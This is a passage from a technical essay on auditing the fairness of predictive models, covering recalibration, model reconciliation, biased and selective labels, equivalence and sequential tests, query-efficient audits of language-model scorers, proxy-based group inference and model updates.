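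Platt scaling, and any other recalibration method that maps different scores to different new scores, therefore cannot guarantee calibration under every distribution, even with unlimited data. Sorting the scores into a fixed number of bins can provide that guarantee. With ten bins of 10,000 people each, Gupta and colleagues' bound puts all ten estimated outcome rates within 0.019 of the true rates with 90% confidence, but each rate is only an average over its bin.

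### When feature values repeat

Barber's theorems assume that feature vectors never repeat. Lee and Barber later worked out what happens when some do. Let M now be the effective support size, the number of different feature vectors needed to cover most of the population. Distribution-free intervals cannot shrink to zero if M is much larger than n². If M is much smaller than n², the best possible length does shrink to zero, roughly in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). Lee and Barber's method achieves this rate if the feature vectors are about equally common and the auditor starts from a good guess at f*. Knowing the distribution of the features doesn't improve the lower limit on length.

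The threshold is n² because n records form about n²/2 pairs. With 20 yes-or-no features and all combinations equally common, M is about a million. A sample of 100,000 people then contains roughly 4,800 matching pairs, enough for a useful estimate of the departure, although about 91% of the combinations don't appear in the sample. With 40 such features, the expected number of matching pairs in a sample of the same size is 0.005.

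Some combinations of features are more common than others, so real files match more often than this. But the matches mostly involve people with common features. An applicant with an unusual work history probably has no match, so the auditor would learn little from the estimate about how the model treats her.

### Whether an individual probability is a fact

If every file is unique, f*(x) is supposed to be one person's probability, and it isn't obvious that such a probability exists. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) discusses an insurer that wants the probability that Alice will die within a year. It could use the death rate among women of her age, or among people with her blood pressure or her job, and these rates will differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Using everything known about Alice doesn't solve it, because nobody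 else would be left in the class.

Roth and colleagues also describe two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so the probability is always 0 or 1. No record of the weather could distinguish them. Roth and colleagues conclude that individual probabilities are unknowable and doubt that learning them is a meaningful goal. They cite a 2003 theorem by Sandroni that makes the problem worse for auditors. If a test of forecasts against outcomes is guaranteed to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing about them can pass it too.

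Tests that compare two forecasters don't have this weakness, and Roth and colleagues build on them. Their procedure, Reconcile, takes two models that disagree:

1. Find the people whose two scores differ by more than ε, and separate those for whom the first model's score is higher from those for whom it is lower.
2. Compare each model's average score with the average outcome in each set. The models' averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is wrong by at least ε/2.
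3. Pick the model and set with the largest error, weighted by the size of the set, and shift that model's scores there by the average error, the same correction as in multicalibration.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of people.

If the models start with squared errors B₁ and B₂, this takes at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. Ignoring constants and logarithms, limiting disagreements of more than 0.1 to a tenth of the population takes about 800,000 records.

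*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to implement the procedure. On five datasets common in fairness research, including COMPAS and German credit records, the procedure converged quickly, and the models ended up making almost identical predictions. The paper also found an advantage over averaging the models. If one model is accurate for a large enough minority group and the others aren't, reconciling them makes the others more accurate for that group.

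Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. In the running example, both f and 1 − f give someone with a 25% chance of repaying the same score as someone with a 93% chance. Every correction depends only on the two scores, so the reconciled models can't separate these applicants either. The models could agree completely and still have a departure of at least 0.075.

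A third model that separates them would expose the error, so it matters who can propose one. Roth and colleagues suggest attaching a fixed set of test data to a deployed model and letting anyone challenge the model by naming a group of people. If the group is large and the model's average score for it is wrong, the procedure corrects the model. The number of challenges one dataset can support grows exponentially with its size. I think an auditor could reasonably certify that a model had survived a stated set of challenges, because that can be checked even if Alice's probability can't.

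Some people will still get different scores from equally good models. Since there are few such people, Roth and colleagues suggest that an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score is more favourable to the person.

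## When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

So far the standard has been f*, the average recorded outcome among people with the same features. But that outcome may not measure what the decision-maker cares about. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need care, but may only have data on what their care cost. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but may only have their supervisors' ratings.

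Let T be the outcome the decision-maker cares about, and let t*(x, s) = E[T | X = x, S = s] be its average among people in group s with features x. If Y and T differ, a model can match f* exactly and still be far from t*. More data on Y won't help, because it only makes f* easier to estimate.

### A health score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th case by case.

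The researchers had the score's inputs, its predictions and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The model did not use race. It took a year of insurance claims and predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
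| Next year's cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A calibration audit that used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong. But at the score cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

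Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, and to lower trust between Black patients and doctors. A more accurate cost model would still have underestimated how ill Black patients are, because the costs themselves are too low a measure of their illness.

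To estimate the effect on care, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A selection-rate audit would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so about 4.5% of them were above the cut-off, compared with 2.8% of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients is therefore 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. Enforcing demographic parity would have cut the Black share of patients above the cut-off to 11.9%, but based on their health, it should have been much larger.

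Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
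| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these outcomes, but the choice nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The score's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The manufacturer then replaced cost with an index of cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

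### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital had a cost for every patient, but a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the job performance only of people it hires. Researchers call such data selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and credit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in bail cases, two steps determine whose outcomes are observed. A judge sets the amount, and the defendant then pays it or stays in jail.

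Selective labels can make an error-rate test meaningless. Suppose the audited model made all of a lender's decisions. The lender knows the outcomes only for applicants the model approved, so the measured true positive rate and false positive rate are both 100% in every group, and the model passes equalized odds automatically.

Calibration is also hard to check. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files and a score of 0.8. A loan officer interviews them and approves 500, of whom 400 repay. The repayment rate among approved applicants is 80%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But any number of the 500 rejected applicants might have repaid, so f* for these files could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The squared gap between the score and f* could be as large as 0.16.

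*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates the repayment rate among applicants whom an officer expected to repay, instead of among all applicants.

The range from 0.4 to 0.9 is a partial remedy because it requires no assumption about the rejected applicants. Its width equals the share of applicants the lender rejected, so it is most useful when a lender approves nearly everyone.

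An auditor can narrow the range by comparing strict and lenient officers if the lender assigns applicants to them at random. Suppose a lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants with the same file, and 560 repay. Then f* must be between 0.56 and 0.76, so the score of 0.8 is too high. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 300 approvals add 160 repayers, a rate of 53%. If the 200 applicants the lenient officer rejects would also repay at no higher a rate than those 300, f* is at most 0.67.

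The most direct remedy is to accept some people at random. If the lender approves 25 of the 500 rejected applicants at random and 10 repay, the estimate of f* is (400 + 0.4 × 500)/1,000 = 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05. This method needs no assumptions about the officers, but 15 of the 25 loans default. A judge could hardly use it, because it would mean releasing dangerous defendants at random.

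Without some random acceptance, the usual statistical corrections can fail. They give more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones, so every kind of applicant must have some chance of acceptance. If a lender rejects everyone below a cut-off, there are no accepted applicants below it to reweight. Retraining on accepted cases can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which every person the model accepts has a good outcome, so retraining keeps pushing the model towards an extreme, arbitrarily far from the correct solution.

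Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does, but the audit then relies on a second model that nobody can check on rejected applicants. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use outcomes, but it may still be the wrong target.

Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias. Researchers can misjudge a diagnostic test's accuracy if only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983 on diagnostic tests.

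### Accurate risk scores and a single threshold

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should build the most accurate risk estimates they can, using protected traits where these improve accuracy, and then apply the same threshold to everyone.

Their main example is whether to detain defendants before trial. Let r be the chance that a defendant commits a violent crime if released, b the benefit of preventing the crime, and c the cost of detention to the defendant and society. Detention does more good than harm when

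r × b ≥ c, or r ≥ c/b

If preventing a crime is worth four times the cost of detention, the threshold is 25%. The threshold is the same for every group if the benefit of preventing a crime and the cost of detention are the same for everyone.

In data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The best policy that equalizes false positive rates there detains white defendants above a risk of about 17% and Black defendants above about 31%. (The 2018 text gives these figures the other way round, but the harms it then describes only make sense in this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then stay in jail even though detention does more harm than good. A Black defendant with a 30% risk would go free, and because most victims of violent crime know their attacker, much of the resulting harm would fall on Black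 communities. Both groups could be better off with a single threshold of 25%.

A developer can also equalize false positive rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this by giving high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, which is barely better than random. The Black defendants still detained at that point were there because of bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest.

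A group's false positive rate can improve when its situation gets worse. If police begin arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release them because they are unlikely to be violent, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. This happens because the number of non-violent defendants rises while the number of people wrongly detained stays the same.

The 2023 journal version of the paper claims more broadly that formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal.

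Corbett-Davies and Goel recognize that recorded outcomes can be wrong. For example, police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk for Black people. They recommend predicting an outcome less prone to this bias, such as arrest for a violent crime. They also accept that a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But they deny that parity or equal error rates are a general solution to biased data.

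### Why parity might be a better guide

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, start from the gap between what a decision-maker wants to know and what it can measure. A college may care about an applicant's potential, but it sees exam results and survey answers. Any fairness method has to assume something about this gap, and they describe two common assumptions:

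- **What you see is what you get:** people who look similar in the data really are similar for the purpose of the decision.
- **We're all equal:** the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real quality, so any large difference between them in the data comes from how the data were produced.

According to research, some verbal questions in the SAT, a US college entrance exam, work differently for African-American students. A college that relied on SAT scores would treat a flaw in the exam as a difference in ability.

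Under the second assumption, they prove that decisions with approximate parity are non-discriminatory. By this they mean that the path from people's real qualities to decisions distorts differences between groups little, relative to how much it distorts differences within them. If the groups do differ, parity can discriminate against the group that performs better. The assumption can also express a value. For example, an admissions office might believe that the groups differ because of unequal schooling and decide that applicants shouldn't bear the consequences.

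Suppose the lender in the running example wrongly records some repaid loans in group 1 as defaults, so that a member with features x repays with probability √x but is recorded as repaying with probability x. The true repayment rate in group 1 is ∫ √x dx = 2/3, the same as in group 2. The true repayment probabilities also have the same distribution in both groups, so the correct scores satisfy demographic parity. The table gives each score's average squared distance from the true probabilities.

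| Score | If the record is right | If the record is biased |
|---|---|---|
| f* | 0 | 0.017 |
| g, the most accurate score with parity | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1/2 for everyone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Chzhen and Schreuder's f | 0.104 | 0.102 |

If the record is biased, g is half as far from the truth as f* by this measure. It still has some error because it lowers group 2's scores as well as raising group 1's. Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor is about six times as far from the truth as f*, even though it also satisfies parity and the groups really are equal. Friedler and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this predictor, because their measure compares the groups' overall distributions, which stay the same when people within a group swap scores.

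An auditor would see the same features, groups and recorded outcomes in both columns, so no calculation on that data could show which column applies.

### Recovering the right classifier from biased data

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) give conditions under which a fairness constraint makes a classifier more accurate. They assume the training data are reliable for group A but biased against group B in up to two ways. Some members of group B may be missing from the data, at rates that depend on their true outcomes, and some whose true outcome T is 1 may have a recorded outcome Y of 0.

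They also make the strong assumption that the best classifier for each group selects the same share of people and has the same error rate, with its errors spread evenly, so the groups have equal true base rates. They further assume that the bias affects everyone in group B with the same true outcome equally, whatever their features, that the classifier can use group membership, and that data is unlimited.

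Take a population in which group B is a quarter of the people and half of each group is qualified on paper. Of those who are, 80% would do the job well, as would 20% of the rest. The best classifier selects everyone who is qualified on paper and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose that supervisors record half of group B's good workers as bad. Only 40% of group B's qualified people then have a good record, so ordinary training rejects the whole group:

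| Classifier | Error on the biased record | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Select the qualified in both groups | 23.75% | 20% |
| Select the qualified in group A only | 21.25% | 27.5% |
| Select nobody | 43.75% | 50% |

Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, rules out the second row. The classifier can't reject all of group B unless it also rejects all of group A, which would cause far more errors. The best classifier still meets the constraint on the biased record, because the mislabelling removes the same proportion of good workers among the qualified and the unqualified. Its measured true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

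Blum and Stangl prove that training with this constraint recovers the best classifier for any amount of this bias, unless the bias removes all the evidence, if group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below 25%. The error-rate limit rises to a third if group B is at most a quarter of the population.

Other criteria can fail on the same data. The mislabelled workers count as false positives, so in this example the best classifier has a measured false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B. An equalized-odds audit would reject it. Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. If half of group B's good workers are missing and the best classifier makes no errors, it selects half of group A but only a third of the group B members who remain. (Blum and Stangl say that parity has similar problems with mislabelling, but in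 the example above it leads to the right classifier, since mislabelling doesn't change how many people are qualified on paper.)

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of classifiers. It still assumes that the most accurate classifier in the class is fair, and it requires that classifier to be robust. If the best classifier has different true positive rates across groups, as f* does in the original running example, the constraint moves the model away from it. The proof also fails if supervisors are biased mainly against borderline candidates, because the bias then depends on a person's features.

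### Auditing the labels

Recent work treats the outcome column itself as something to audit. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels had a large effect on fairness across many metrics, models and datasets. When labels are biased against a group, adding more of its members to the training data can worsen the model's results for that group, because the model learns from more mislabeled examples. The paper recommends that developers compare several possible outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and use scarce data on disadvantaged groups for evaluation first and training second.

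*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) calculates how much of the bias in a label passes into a model that predicts the label perfectly from an application. In its example, with gender as the group, the added bias is

(men's average advantage in the labels) × (how much more likely male-presenting features are to belong to a man than female-presenting ones)

Suppose reviewers give men 10 points too many. If male-presenting applications have a 70% chance of coming from a man and female-presenting ones have a 30% chance, the model gives the male-presenting version 4 extra points. A developer can reduce this gap by using features that reveal less about gender. The resulting model would have a higher error against the recorded labels, so an audit based on those labels would rate it as worse even though it had improved.

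An auditor may also find biased labels without knowing the right ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests this on images where annotators outlined objects. Its audit looks for labels that do not fit the patterns in the rest of the data, and it detected which subgroup had more errors and in which direction. The method works for moderate bias but can fail once the errors look like a normal part of the data. According to the paper, its measures are signs of possible bias, not estimates of the error rate. Loan and hiring records are probably harder to audit this way, because an outline can visibly miss the edge of an object, but a wrong performance rating may look normal.

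### When a departure from f* is a correction

Let d = f − f* be the amount by which a model changes a person's score from f*, and let e = t* − f* be the amount by which f* is wrong about the outcome that matters. Then

E[(f − t*)²] = E[e²] − 2E[de] + E[d²]

Since E[e²] is the error of f* itself, the model improves on f* only if

2E[de] > E[d²]

The left side is large when the model raises the scores of people whose outcomes the record understates and lowers the scores of people whose outcomes the record overstates. The right side is the departure from f*. If the record is right, e is zero and any departure makes the scores less accurate. In the biased version of the running example, the left side is 0.017 for g and the right side is 0.008, so g is a correction. For Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor, the two sides are 0.018 and 0.104, so most of its departure is error.

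The audits in earlier sections can at best estimate or bound the right side. To estimate the left side, an auditor needs evidence about e from outside the recorded outcomes. One way to get it is to check a random sample of those outcomes against another source, such as bank statements. In the biased version of the running example, a third of group 1's recorded defaults are really repaid loans, so an auditor who checked 100 of those recorded defaults would expect to find about 33 mistakes. If the records were correct, the auditor would find none.

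Another source is a second outcome closer to the purpose of the decision, such as the blood tests and diagnoses in the health study. If people with the same score differ by group on that outcome, the gap shows which group's scores need correcting and by roughly how much. People whom the lender or employer rejected may have no outcome to check, and the most reliable way to get one is to accept some applicants at random.

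A difference in recorded base rates isn't enough to show that the record is wrong, because it could reflect a real difference, a biased record or both. The group with the lower selection rate also isn't always the one that needs the correction. In the health study, the score favoured that group. A lender that values parity for its own sake doesn't need to show that the record is wrong. But if it says that its scores are more accurate than the record suggests, it should be able to show which recorded outcomes are wrong, for whom and by how much.

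## From an audit sample to the deployed model

Once an auditor has chosen a criterion and an outcome, they still see only some of the people the model will score. Suppose a lender approves about half of all applicants, and the auditor checks 30 people from each of two groups. The standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.129

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, or about 25 percentage points. If the auditor finds identical approval rates, the true rates could still differ by up to about 25 points in either direction.

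An audit report might describe this result as "no significant disparity found". That means only that the data are compatible with no gap, and they are also compatible with a large one. In the running example, a lender that approves everyone with a true chance of at least 1/2 approves 50% of group 1 and 75% of group 2. A standard test on 30 people per group would miss this difference almost half the time.

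Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side takes 2 × 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 770 people per group. If one group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample would need more than 38,000 applicants to include that many of its members. With only 30 people in the small group, the margin is still about 18 points even with unlimited data on the larger group. A test of true positive rates needs even more people, because it uses only those who would repay.

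### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it, so a lender is more likely to pass with a small sample than with a large one. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance δ. The auditor certifies the model only if the data rule out a gap that large in either direction.

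The auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies between −δ and δ. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so a model whose true gap is δ or more passes at most about 5% of the time. The table shows how often models with smaller gaps would pass when the tolerance δ is 5 points and approval rates are near 50%.

| People per group | 95% margin, in points | Passes if the true gap is 0 | Passes if the true gap is 3 points |
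|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±25 | Never | Never |
| 770 | ±5 | 25% | 13% |
| 1,700 | ±3.4 | 80% | 32% |
| 7,700 | ±1.6 | Nearly always | 80% |

Even a model with exact parity would usually fail an audit with 770 people per group. This would hurt honest lenders, but it would give them a reason to supply more data.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still uses the weaker basis, certifying a model as fair whenever its test fails to reject the hypothesis that the gap is exactly zero. With 30 people per group, a rule of this kind would certify the lender in the running example almost half the time.

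The intervals behind Tang and colleagues' test are more useful than the certificate. Empirical likelihood reweights the people in the sample just enough to produce a given gap, and rejects the gap if this takes too much reweighting. The guarantee holds in large samples of independent random draws from the population. In simulations with 2,000 records and two groups, their 95% regions contained the true values 94.8% of the time, compared with 90% for an earlier resampling method. A simplified version finished one set of simulations in about 2 seconds, while resampling took 50 minutes.

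Their analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, also gives an interval that is too narrow. Among defendants labelled high risk, they estimate that Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points for the gap. In ProPublica's published counts, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants with this label reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants, a gap of 3.8 points. The width of the interval matches the sampling error in the Black rate alone, as if the white rate were known exactly. Allowing for error in both rates gives an interval from about 0 to 7.7 points, so an auditor could not tell from these data whether the gap is within a 5-point tolerance.

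### Certifying many subgroups at once

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate more harmful than a false alarm, so they set a stricter standard for certificates. They limit the expected share of flags that are wrong, but for certificates they limit the chance that even one is wrong. As in an equivalence test, they certify a subgroup only if they can reject the hypothesis that its disparity exceeds the tolerance.

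They find the necessary margin with the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement.
2. Measure how far each subgroup's disparity moves from its original value, scale the movement by the subgroup's size, and record the largest result.
3. Repeat this 500 times, and take the value that 90% of the results fall below.
4. Certify the subgroups that clear the tolerance by this margin.

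The margin covers all the subgroups together because it comes from the largest movement in each round. The auditor needs independent draws from the population that the developer did not use to train the model.

The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. Cherian and Candès tested it with the chance of any false certificate capped at 10%. In a difficult case, where every subgroup was almost exactly at the tolerance, at least one certificate was false in 17% of trials with 400 records and 9.5% with 1,600. In an easier case, the method certified only 14.5% of the subgroups within the tolerance when it had 100 records, but 71% when it had 1,600. Flags were more reliable. On census data, with the expected share of false flags capped at 10%, the actual share was at most 4.5% at every sample size from 100 to 3,200.

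### Auditing while decisions arrive

An auditor may want to check a lender's decisions as they come in. If the auditor runs an ordinary 5% test after every batch, each test is another chance of a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, found that this kind of repeated testing could produce false alarm rates of around 50%.

They replace it with a wager. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model treats the groups differently. In each round she chooses a stake λ between −1/2 and 1/2, and then sees the decisions D₁ and D₂ for one new person from each group. Her wealth is multiplied by

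1 + λ(D₁ − D₂)

With a stake of 1/2, the auditor gains 50% if the lender approves only the person from group 1, loses 50% if it approves only the person from group 2, and otherwise breaks even. If the approval rates are equal, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the chance that her wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her wealth after every decision and report a disparity as soon as it reaches $20.

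If the true gap is Δ and the allowed false alarm rate is α, the expected number of rounds is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²))

At a 5% false alarm rate, a 5-point gap therefore takes nearly five times as long to detect as a 10-point gap. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the wager almost always detected the disparity sooner than repeated tests with the same false alarm rate. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) uses the same kind of wager for audits of several data streams.

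A gambler who hasn't reached $20 may need more data, so the test can reveal a disparity but can't certify parity. Chugg and colleagues also have a version that ignores gaps below a tolerance, but it too can only find violations. To certify that the gap is within δ, an auditor could instead run two games, one betting that the gap is below δ and the other that it is above −δ. Certifying the model only after the gambler reached $20 in both games would be a sequential equivalence test.

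The method doesn't need a random sample of the population. If a lender's records over-represent some regions, the auditor can give people from the other regions more weight. But everyone must have some chance of appearing in the records, and the auditor must know those chances or be able to bound the error in their estimates. Large weights also raise the bound on the expected number of rounds, by about a hundredfold if the records contain some kinds of people at a tenth of their true share.

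### Fewer queries to a language model

Choosing cases deliberately can save a lot of money when an auditor pays for each query. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) audit language models that score texts. They measure the gap between two groups in AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Their auditor has a pool of about 50,000 texts whose groups and correct labels are already known, and pays only for the model's scores.

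After each batch of queries, the auditor trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest gap consistent with those scores and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most. The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a limit.

| Audited model | Error limit | Chosen queries | Random queries, balanced by group |
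|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, matching biographies to occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, matching biographies to occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased. That classifier's gap was about 0.14, whereas the gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

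The two small models also give an upper and a lower estimate of the gap. The true gap lay between these estimates more than 95% of the time on the hate-speech task, but less often on the biographies. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the range carries no guarantee when the small models are built differently from the audited one, and that it describes the model only at the time of the audit.

Stronger guarantees require stronger assumptions. Ajarra and Basu prove that if the model belongs to a known class of limited complexity, an audit can reach an error of ε with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, instead of the 1/ε² that random sampling needs. Most of these guarantees also depend on the provider answering auditors the same way it answers ordinary users, which it may not do.

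### When the auditor doesn't know people's groups

Many auditors have decisions but no record of who belongs to which group. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that US lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. A common substitute is to use census data to estimate the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement.

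The difficulty is that the census links names and addresses to race, and the lender's file links them to decisions, but neither source links race to decisions. Take two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Neighbourhood B | 10 | 90 | 50 |

If the auditor assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group, the approval rates are 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 points. If the auditor instead assumes that approval is unrelated to group within each neighbourhood, the rates are 68% and 52%, a gap of 16 points.

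Neither figure is certain. In neighbourhood A, at most 10 of the 70 approvals went to group 2, so group 1 received 60 to 70. In neighbourhood B, group 1 received 0 to 10. The lender therefore approved 60 to 80 of the 100 people in group 1, and group 2 received the other 40 to 60 of the 120 approvals. The gap in approval rates could be 0 to 40 percentage points, even though the address predicts a person's group correctly 90% of the time.

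Kallus and colleagues prove that, for two groups, bounds of this kind are the tightest possible without further assumptions. Data on more applicants from the same neighbourhoods would not narrow them. The bounds shrink to a single value only if every combination of name and address determines either the applicant's group or the decision. Assuming that approval is unrelated to group within a neighbourhood also gives a single value, but that assumption is hard to defend because an address captures few of the reasons groups might get different decisions.

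They tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race, so the true gap was known. The data had no surnames, so they used county and income as proxies. Every range contained both the true gap and zero, so an auditor could not have said which group the lender favoured. Better proxies can help. In a study of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data showed that a dosing model was less likely to recommend a high dose correctly for Asian patients than for others.

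An equivalence test must account for this uncertainty as well as sampling error. The auditor could certify parity only if the whole range fell within the tolerance, and a range of 0 to 40 points would not.

### New thresholds and new applicants

A lender can fail the same audit later without changing its model. Suppose the lender in the running example uses the true chances f* and approves everyone above a cut-off c. It approves a share 1 − c of group 1 and 1 − c² of group 2, so the impact ratio for group 1 is

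(1 − c)/(1 − c²) = 1/(1 + c)

With a cut-off of 0.2, the ratio of the groups' approval rates is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the lender later raises the cut-off to 0.5 to be more cautious, the ratio falls to 0.67, which fails. An audit of the scores could have shown this in advance, but an audit of the decisions covers only the cut-off in use at the time.

A change in the applicants can have the same effect. Suppose the cut-off stays at 0.2, but a recession changes the density of X in group 1 from uniform to 2(1 − x), so low values become more common. The lender now approves 64% of group 1 and still 96% of group 2, so the ratio is again 0.67.

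Cherian and Candès extend their bootstrap to changes of this kind. The auditor gives more weight to people in the sample who resemble the expected new applicants, and calculates one margin that covers a family of smooth reweightings, so the auditor doesn't have to predict the exact change. In simulations with a 90% target, the margin was large enough between 88.5% and 95.5% of the time. But reweighting can't represent people who never appear in the sample. If the test uses outcomes, it also assumes that people with the same features keep repaying at the same rate.

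The alternative is to keep auditing. Chugg and colleagues' betting test needs no changes to cover new applicants or a retrained model. If a gap opens after n rounds and never falls below some minimum size, the expected detection time is at most n plus the usual time for a gap of that size. If the gap closes again, the test is not guaranteed to detect it.

### Which model updates keep the audited gap

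An audit can take months, and a lender may want to replace its model before the audit is finished. An earlier proposal required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the auditor's test cases, which allowed little substantial change. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* requires the new model to preserve only the audited property, such as the gap in selection rates.

The lender tells the auditor what kind of model it may switch to, such as a neural network instead of a logistic regression. The auditor estimates the current gap from the pool of labelled cases, then looks for models of the new kind whose gap is within ε of it. The paper calls these models the prospect class. The lender can switch to any of them without changing the audited gap by more than ε.

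The auditor needs more data for this than for a single model, because some of the many candidates will appear to have the right gap by chance. If the lender has a finite list of candidates, the paper's bound grows with the logarithm of their number. With a 5% chance of failure, going from one candidate to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only 2.4.

For an infinite class, the paper introduces the statistical parity (SP) dimension. It resembles the VC dimension, but it counts two ways of dividing people into selected and rejected as the same if they produce the same difference in selection rates between groups. For example, models that separate people with a straight line can divide three people in eight ways. If two of them are from one group and one is from the other, the difference between the groups' selection rates can take only five values.

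The number of cases needed to find one model with the right gap is roughly proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε². If the SP dimension is infinite, no number of cases is enough. The upper bound also depends on the balance between groups, and is about 2.8 times as high for a pool split 90/10 as for an even split. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so by this measure auditing the gap is no harder than learning the model.

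Finding every model in the prospect class is much harder. For infinite classes, the paper draws candidate models at random and estimates the share that keep the gap. Its experiments replaced a logistic regression with neural networks and random forests. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on COMPAS data and 0.008 on student records.

A model in the prospect class can still treat individuals very differently from the one it replaces. In the running example, a lender could replace Chzhen and Schreuder's f with 1 − f and keep its parity certificate, even though the change reverses every decision at a cut-off of 1/2.

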